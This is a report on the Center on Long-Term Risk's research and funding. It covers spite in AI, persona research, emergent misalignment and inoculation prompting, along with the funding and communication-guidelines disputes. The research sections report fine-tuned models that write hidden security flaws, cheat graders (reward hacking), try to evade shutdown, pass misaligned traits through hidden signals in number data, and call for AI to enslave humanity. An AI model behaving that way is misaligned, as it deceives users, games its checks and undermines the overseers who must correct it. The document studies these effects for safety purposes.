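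- **Intimidation.** Others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost, so training rewards its spite.
- **Competition.** If developers keep only the highest scorer, an agent with 10 points can beat a rival with 12 by reaching 13 or by dragging the rival down to 9.
- **Imitation.** People often retaliate when it does them no good, and a model that learns from them may pick up the motive.
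- **Faulty generalization.** Agents might learn to threaten unlimited revenge. If the threat deters everyone during training, no agent ever carries it out, and training never corrects its severity.

Developers could address these causes by scoring agents on their own performance rather than their rank, replacing some zero-sum games with other tasks, and filtering vengeful behavior out of human data. They would still need to distinguish spite from useful punishment, because an AI that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. An AI known to be less spiteful might also get worse deals from its rivals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already committed to a strategy. They consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm.

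A more basic difficulty is that these measures matter most when alignment fails, which is also when developers have the least control over an AI's goals. If goals that form early in training tend to last, developers might be able to prevent spiteful ones even if they got other goals wrong. But they would have to predict both what the AI learns early and how that develops into its final goals. Macé and his coauthors thought this might be impossible, but kept working on it partly because some of the remedies required little effort.

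*Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, which Jim Buhler wrote in 2024 (Buhler 2025), defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering. Spite is slightly different, because a purely spiteful agent wants its victim's wishes to fail, whether or not the victim feels anything. Buhler thinks some spite may be desirable because it protects an agent from bullying. CLR might therefore want to reduce sadism in AI systems while leaving some of their spite intact.

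### From measurement to personas

In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), Mia Taylor described plans to test models for properties that would make them more likely to contribute to s-risks, including spite, excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and tendencies to escalate conflicts and to make large threats. In one experiment under way at the time, CLR's Maxime Riché was training models to be spiteful in simple games and then checking whether they were spiteful elsewhere. Other planned studies would compare models from different companies or test whether training a model to resist exploitation also made it more punitive.

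The tests had to indicate how two powerful AIs would behave in a real conflict, but nobody could simulate such a conflict well enough to check them. Taylor's substitute was to see whether a test predicted behavior across the situations researchers could create. She was "fairly uncertain" that results would apply to later systems, and expected much of the benefit to come from the skills CLR's researchers would gain.

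CLR has since replaced this plan with its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, which focuses more on how malicious traits arise and how to steer them than on measuring them. It also covers AI that wants to cause suffering even when it is not in a conflict. Because CLR has no access to the future systems it fears, and no particular path to catastrophe stands out, it looks for lessons from present models that might apply in many different futures.

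A persona is a set of correlated traits that a language model displays, such as helpfulness or malice. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) argues that models pick up these sets from the text they first train on. In human writing, someone who cheats customers is also more likely to lie and bully. Training that strengthens one of those traits may therefore bring out the others, even though no training example contained them.

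### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from an experiment that CLR helped to run, which was first published in 2025 and extended in *Nature* in January 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, which it didn't mention.

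The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests, but its behavior also changed outside programming. When the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes called for AI to enslave humanity, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. It classed about 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, and none of the original model's. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and they also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the *Nature* version, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

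Several controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either. Such a model helps people who ask for something dangerous, whereas the insecure-code model usually refuses those requests but may give malicious answers to innocent questions. The most informative control kept the same insecure answers but had the user request them for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. In these examples, the assistant was doing what the user wanted rather than sabotaging them. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model's behavior depends on the intent implied by the examples.

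They also trained models on number sequences that an AI had produced under instructions to be evil. They left those instructions out of the training data, but numbers such as 666 were common. This caused misalignment too, most strongly when the test questions resembled the training format. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which training on a misaligned model's numbers spread misalignment even after researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, so screening training data for offensive content may not be enough to prevent it.

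Betley and his coauthors also found the effect in a language model that had never been trained to be a polite assistant. The effect may therefore not depend on that training, which might have contributed by also teaching the model what a bad assistant is like. The result was harder to interpret, though, because the model answered everything in code, and an answer that made a web page display "join my cult" counted as both insecure code and misalignment.

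Evidence from models' internal activity also supports the persona explanation. According to the *Nature* article, Wang and colleagues, in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that then appears when users ask about unrelated subjects.

### Milder causes

Two further studies from 2025 used training data that looked less harmful. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit a flaw in the grading. The models then cheated at new tasks. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Developers have already seen models cheat during real training, so this is a more plausible route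 to misalignment than deliberate training on insecure code. The authors call their evidence preliminary because their tasks and training methods were artificial.

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste in things like music and architecture. The trained model gave misaligned answers to the original test questions an average of 15.9 percent of the time. Nobody had told the model that produced the training data to be malicious, and further tests suggested that the tastes' unpopularity caused the misalignment. This is hard to explain if a model must see harmful behavior to become harmful. It fits the persona account better, assuming the model associates unpopular tastes with an antisocial character.

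These were collaborations, and CLR's share varied. Only one of the *Nature* article's nine authors, Niels Warncke, listed CLR as an affiliation. Jan Betley and Owain Evans were at Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and Daniel Tan, who later joined CLR, was at University College London. Taylor, who was CLR's research director until August 2025, wrote the reward-hacking paper with Betley, Evans and two others. CLR counts Woodruff's study among its own contributions in its annual review.

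### Inoculation prompting

CLR also led work on a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues describe a toy case in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. The developer adds the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, then removes it after training. The model then answers in English, in capital letters.

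The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the examples differ from what it would already produce. A model told to speak Spanish already responds in Spanish, so Spanish examples change it little. The instruction doesn't cover the capital letters, so the model learns to use them generally. This would also explain why the security-class version of the insecure-code experiment was harmless, since the user's request already accounted for the flaws. To suppress malice, a developer would likewise ask for malice during training and drop the request afterward. According to CLR's annual review, Anthropic found the technique effective against cheating on tasks and the broader misalignment that results from it.

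In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke found that some of the apparent benefit may be misleading, because a model can tie what it learns to the exact instruction it saw in training. In the Spanish example, it might use capitals only when told to speak Spanish. Removing the instruction would then weaken both the wanted and the unwanted trait. In their experiments, varying the instruction's wording restored the wanted trait but also brought back more of the unwanted one.

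The unwanted trait can also return when a user writes something similar to the training instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, offers a fix for both problems. Developers pick out examples they are confident are safe and train on them under varied, ordinary prompts, keeping the special instruction for the rest. Leakage fell to the level of a model trained on clean data even when only 5 percent of the data was safe, as long as developers repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training. The method requires developers to know which examples are safe, which may be difficult when the problem is cheating that nobody has noticed.

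*Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Researchers first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns the task, and afterward discard the first adapter. The method can suppress traits that no instruction reliably brings out. It compared well with other methods across nine experiments, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Versions that preserved more of the wanted trait generally suppressed less of the unwanted one.

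### From hostile answers to suffering risks

A model that praises Nazis in a chat is very different from a powerful system that has the goal of making others suffer. Taylor defines an AI as having a goal only if it chooses actions that it believes will promote that goal across a wide range of situations. The insecure-code models behaved inconsistently, and Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behavior as "non-goal-directed". They add that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. To show spite, an experiment would have to give a model repeated chances to hurt someone when doing so would leave the model worse off, which the eight questions do not do.

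The experiments show that developers can produce broadly hostile behavior without intending to, and that the motive implied by the training examples affects the result. This matters for s-risks if the first very powerful systems resemble today's models. Warncke, Riché and Tan call their research "a bit of a bet" on that resemblance. They acknowledge that a perfectly rational AI would act on its goals and beliefs whatever its persona, and that heavy use of reinforcement learning might override traits learned from human text. But they know of nothing else they could study today that is much more likely to apply to future systems. They also think that even if nobody can make an AI aligned, it is worth making it indifferent rather than malicious.

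One reader objected that models now spend much of their training acting in the world and seeing the results, which gives them a more stable central character than the persona account suggests. Another asked which of the many possible personas matter. CLR's researchers have begun to address reinforcement learning. In *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026), Riché, Gillioz and colleagues point out that rewards depend on what a model does and largely don't determine why it does it. Developers might therefore be able to encourage better motives in a model without lowering its reward.

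Buhler also questions whether reducing sadism would reduce s-risks at all. Studying sadism could spread the ideas that encourage it. And if sadistic agents also tend to destroy themselves or others, making them less sadistic could leave more agents alive to fight over the future. He offers no estimate of either effect.

In its most direct work on spite, which remains unpublished, CLR has studied whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful in other settings. This would test the competition mechanism that Macé and his coauthors proposed in 2023. If such training does make models spiteful, developers would know to avoid it. Spite learned this way would also be closer to the preferences CLR fears than hostile answers to a questionnaire are.

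CLR's publications in the first half of 2026 mostly concerned general methods for making a model learn some traits and not others. In its summer update, CLR announced that it would narrow this work to malevolent personas and publish a revised agenda. Its website now lists the *Nature* article by Betley and colleagues under the heading "Research Agenda: Preventing Malevolent AI".

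## Who funds the work, and why its value is disputed

Donations and grants pay for CLR's research, and its income has been uneven. CLR spent $28,422 in 2014, its first year with any expenses, according to its *Transparency* page. Its parent foundation budgeted $994,000 for 2020, enough for about seven full-time staff, according to *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*.

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded the foundation $1,000,000 over two years, which could have covered half of that budget. The grantmaker's main funders were Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

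The next large sums came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications on behalf of wealthy donors. It recommended $1,218,000 for CLR in the second half of 2021, about 13 percent of that round's total, and $1,327,000 in the first half of 2023, about 7 percent. The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn provided the money both times. The fund lists nothing for CLR in 2022, the second half of 2023 or 2024, but its list doesn't record whether CLR applied. Tallinn gave $200,000 in the 2025 round. In 2026 the fund recommended $207,000 from Tallinn and $155,000 from Moskovitz.

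The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in the main 2026 round, so CLR's share is about 0.6 percent. That share fell partly because the rounds grew, but the amount is also little more than a quarter of CLR's 2023 grant.

### The 2023 shortfall and after

CLR entered 2023 short of money, which it blamed on unspecified "recent events" in its appeal to donors. It had cut its planned budget for the year by 30 percent, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts, which stretched its reserves to six months. It hoped to raise at least $750,000, and ideally $2,170,000 or more.

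The accounts since then look healthier, according to Open Charities' *Center on Long-Term Risk*, a page of figures from the official charity register.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3,375,081 | £1,720,947 | £1,654,134 | 15 |
| 2023 | £3,043,328 | £2,007,736 | £2,689,726 | 13 |
| 2024 | £2,310,362 | £2,355,759 | £2,644,329 | 17 |

Assets at the end of 2022 equal that year's income minus its spending, so the new charity started from zero, and some of its income was probably transferred from the Swiss foundation. Spending rose in 2023 despite the planned cuts, perhaps because Tallinn's grant allowed CLR to reverse some of them. In 2024 CLR spent slightly more than it received and ended the year with assets worth about 13 months of spending.

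On 4 December 2025, CLR appealed for another $400,000 so it could pay for computing and hire three to five staff while keeping a year's spending in reserve.

The appeal followed a year of leadership changes. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left in August, while Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke led the empirical research. CLR wrote that staff departures in 2024 and 2025 had forced it to cut back on community building.

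### Macroscopic Ventures and the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended no funding for CLR in 2024, yet CLR took in £2.3 million that year. CLR names Macroscopic Ventures among its donors but does not say how much Macroscopic gave.

Macroscopic Ventures began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. It later took its present name. The forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the organization's aims as reducing the risk of conflict, preventing malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. These aims overlap with CLR's work on conflict and malevolence, and with its early interest in digital minds. Macroscopic Ventures gave away around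 $30 million in 2025, roughly ten times what CLR spent in 2024.

It also invested in two early funding rounds of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Some of the money for research on the worst outcomes of AI may therefore depend on Anthropic's success.

In May 2021 Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. CLR said in its appeal for 2023 that it had helped build up the field of cooperative AI, which suggests that its role was mainly intellectual. The foundation has since helped pay for CLR's unpublished experiments on spite, so Macroscopic Ventures, which has funded CLR directly, may also have supported it through the foundation.

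### The communication guidelines

Open Philanthropy made its 2019 grant with a public reservation. It shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore "felt ambivalent" about the foundation's work, though entirely positive about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage longtermists to emphasize goals that people with different values share.

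The foundation's managers had begun writing rules for such communication in March 2019. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that a reader might try to cause human extinction if they believed that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should do whatever they themselves think best even if almost everyone objects, and that they should act on their ideas literally.

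The managers already argued against the second belief and regarded the third as central to effective altruism, so they asked people to promote the first one less. They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall", and suggested circulating riskier material privately. Writers who still wanted to discuss the larger question should "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their position. The advice covered everything from personal blogs to scholarly publications, and writers were to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted.

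Nick Beckstead, one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, wrote a matching document for other longtermists. In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain terrible suffering, to state assumptions such as that future lives will be good on average, and to avoid suggesting that longtermism is only about extinction. Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom were among those who endorsed his guidelines.

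Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the institute, received both documents in July 2019, the month of the grant. In an essay that October, he alleged that a funder's views were shaping what suffering-focused writers said in public. The foundation's guidelines suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation, which defends the great value of a long future. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, had told Knutsson that the effort meant promoting pessimism about the future and s-risks "to a lesser extent". Knutsson reports that he was told he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, and that after talking with a manager, he thought the grant might not have happened without the guidelines.

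Knutsson was especially troubled that the effort extended to academic work. Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson declined, and Torges dropped the matter. When Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, it replied that it had nothing to add to its public description. Torges did not answer similar questions. Knutsson wrote that he did not have conclusive evidence for every concern and did not accuse the foundation's staff of malice.

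The foundation defended the arrangement in its plans for 2020, describing the two documents as a way to bring together longtermists focused on extinction and those focused on suffering. It expected Beckstead's guidelines to win s-risks more attention from outside experts and in popular introductions to effective altruism. It also released the guidelines, admitting that it should have published them sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

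One reader called the exchange lopsided because suffering-focused authors had to present arguments against their own moral views. People who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, the reader argued, so they give up little by mentioning it. The foundation replied that both documents called for acknowledging uncertainty while representing one's views honestly. It added that balanced arguments would persuade more effective altruists and that most people it consulted approved.

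The foundation's account supports part of Knutsson's charge. The foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. The guidelines list better access to large donors among the benefits of cooperation. This does not establish that Open Philanthropy made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and the managers had another reason to write them, since a violent act in the name of reducing suffering would have been disastrous for its victims and for their cause. But the honesty clause does not fully answer Knutsson's charge. If enough authors leave out an argument, readers may think it weaker or less common than it is, even though nobody has lied.

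CLR remained cautious after the dispute. In its appeal for 2023, it said that much of its research remained unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could itself do harm. It acknowledged that this made its progress hard for outsiders to review.

### CLR as a funder

CLR also makes grants through the CLR Fund, which lists 46 since September 2018. Of these, 25 paid for research, 12 for university study, five for career support and four for relieving a researcher of teaching duties. The fund does not make grants to CLR itself.

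The largest single payment, $251,060 to the University of Michigan in October 2021, supported the computer scientist Michael Wellman's work on methods for designing and testing AI agents that bargain. The fund's managers hoped it would draw other researchers to bargaining problems and give them tools to use. They disagreed about the merit of this line of research but decided it was "a bet worth taking".

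Most grants were much smaller, and many went to people early in their careers. Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,342.53 during his doctorate, mostly so that he could do research instead of teaching, and now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Warncke received £3,200 for a project with CLR staff before he joined as a fellow. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2018 grant of $27,450 freed him from teaching for a year, and he later became a lead researcher at CLR. Judged by whether recipients went on to work at CLR, the fund has been useful, though some of them might have joined anyway.

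The small size of the field also creates conflicts of interest. The fund identifies three recipients, Johannes Treutlein, Kaj Sotala and Tobias Pulver, as former CLR staff. In Treutlein's and Pulver's cases, two of the three fund managers had worked with the applicant. The fund disclosed this and justified the grants by arguing that funding people within its existing network was particularly cost-effective. Two of the current managers, Tobias Baumann and Stefan Torges, are also CLR trustees.

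The fund used to be open about its doubts over the grants it made. In 2019 it gave $20,000 to a team that had asked for $75,000 to model technology races, and reported that one reviewer had a tentatively negative view of the project. That year it also gave the Wild Animal Initiative $39,200, partly because the fund had plenty of money, though it said the research did not serve its main priorities. It gives reasons like these for the 20 grants it began paying by the end of 2021, but describes each of the 26 later ones in about a line.

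Its giving has since slowed sharply. The fund lists ten grants in 2024, but only three from the start of 2025 to November 2026:

- $1,300 to Anders Cairns Woodruff for research on emergent misalignment
- $5,000 to Matt Hampton for modeling the conditions behind particular harmful scenarios
- £1,200 to Tim Parker for research on "acausal" interactions between AIs, in which agents take account of each other's likely choices without any contact

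### What the money achieves

CLR's appeal for 2023 included a lukewarm testimonial from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of superintelligence. He was glad somebody was doing CLR's job and thought it had occasionally made small amounts of progress he could recognize, but he also thought it spent effort on "obvious dead-ends". Kokotajlo, who had by then left CLR for OpenAI, was much more enthusiastic, saying that the best thinking about s-risks and cooperation between AIs happened at CLR. Both statements come from an appeal for donations, but even Soares's criticism leaves a case for funding CLR, because he thought nobody else was attempting the same job.

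A more fundamental doubt comes from inside the organization. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which Clifton co-wrote, argues that people who are clueless about the distant effects of their actions may have reason to favor nearer-term causes. Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternatives. It is a serious problem for CLR, whose work is meant to do good mainly through its effects on the far future.

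Suppose a donor can pay for treatment that will spare patients 100 units of suffering. The treatment will also change who is born, what they do and eventually how history goes. Depending on which of two equally reasonable sets of assumptions the donor uses, these distant effects either prevent or cause a million units of suffering. The total effect then lies anywhere between 1,000,100 units prevented and 999,900 units caused. The donor cannot assume that the distant effects cancel out, because nothing justifies giving the two cases equal probability. The certain benefit of 100 units is too small to determine whether the treatment reduces suffering overall.

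Bracketing means setting aside the consequences about which the donor is clueless and deciding based on the rest. Here that leaves 100 units in favor of treatment. If the donor is equally clueless about a project to prevent s-risks, and all its expected benefits lie in the distant future, bracketing leaves nothing in its favor, so the donor should pay for the treatment.

Deciding which effects to bracket, or set aside, is difficult. A project might clearly make one kind of future conflict less likely but may also make another more likely, by an amount nobody can estimate. The project looks good if a donor brackets only the second effect, but has no visible benefit if the donor brackets the whole distant future. Without a principled way to choose between these groupings, people can get the answer they want by choosing what to bracket. It is also strange for consequentialists, who judge actions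 by their results, to ignore what may be nearly all of the results. A defender could reply that the distant effects still matter but can't guide the decision.

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Magnus Vinding says he remains skeptical that people are clueless about the long term. He adds that even if they are, some purely consequentialist views avoid this problem and still support a focus on reducing suffering effectively.

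CLR's practical response is research it calls "strategic readiness", which looks for interventions that remain beneficial under deep uncertainty. CLR studies how its work on personas and SPIs could backfire, what conditions would make it safe to put into practice, and which events would show that it was time to do so. Most of this research is unpublished. In its December 2025 appeal, CLR sought money to hire one researcher for it.

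This research could prevent some serious mistakes. CLR might discover, for example, that promoting SPIs too early would make AI developers less willing to use them, and decide to wait. It is less clear that the research can overcome the cluelessness in Clifton's argument, because calling an intervention robust is a judgment about its distant effects. Researchers can check the ways they expect an intervention might backfire, but they would also need some reason to believe that the ones they have missed do not matter more.
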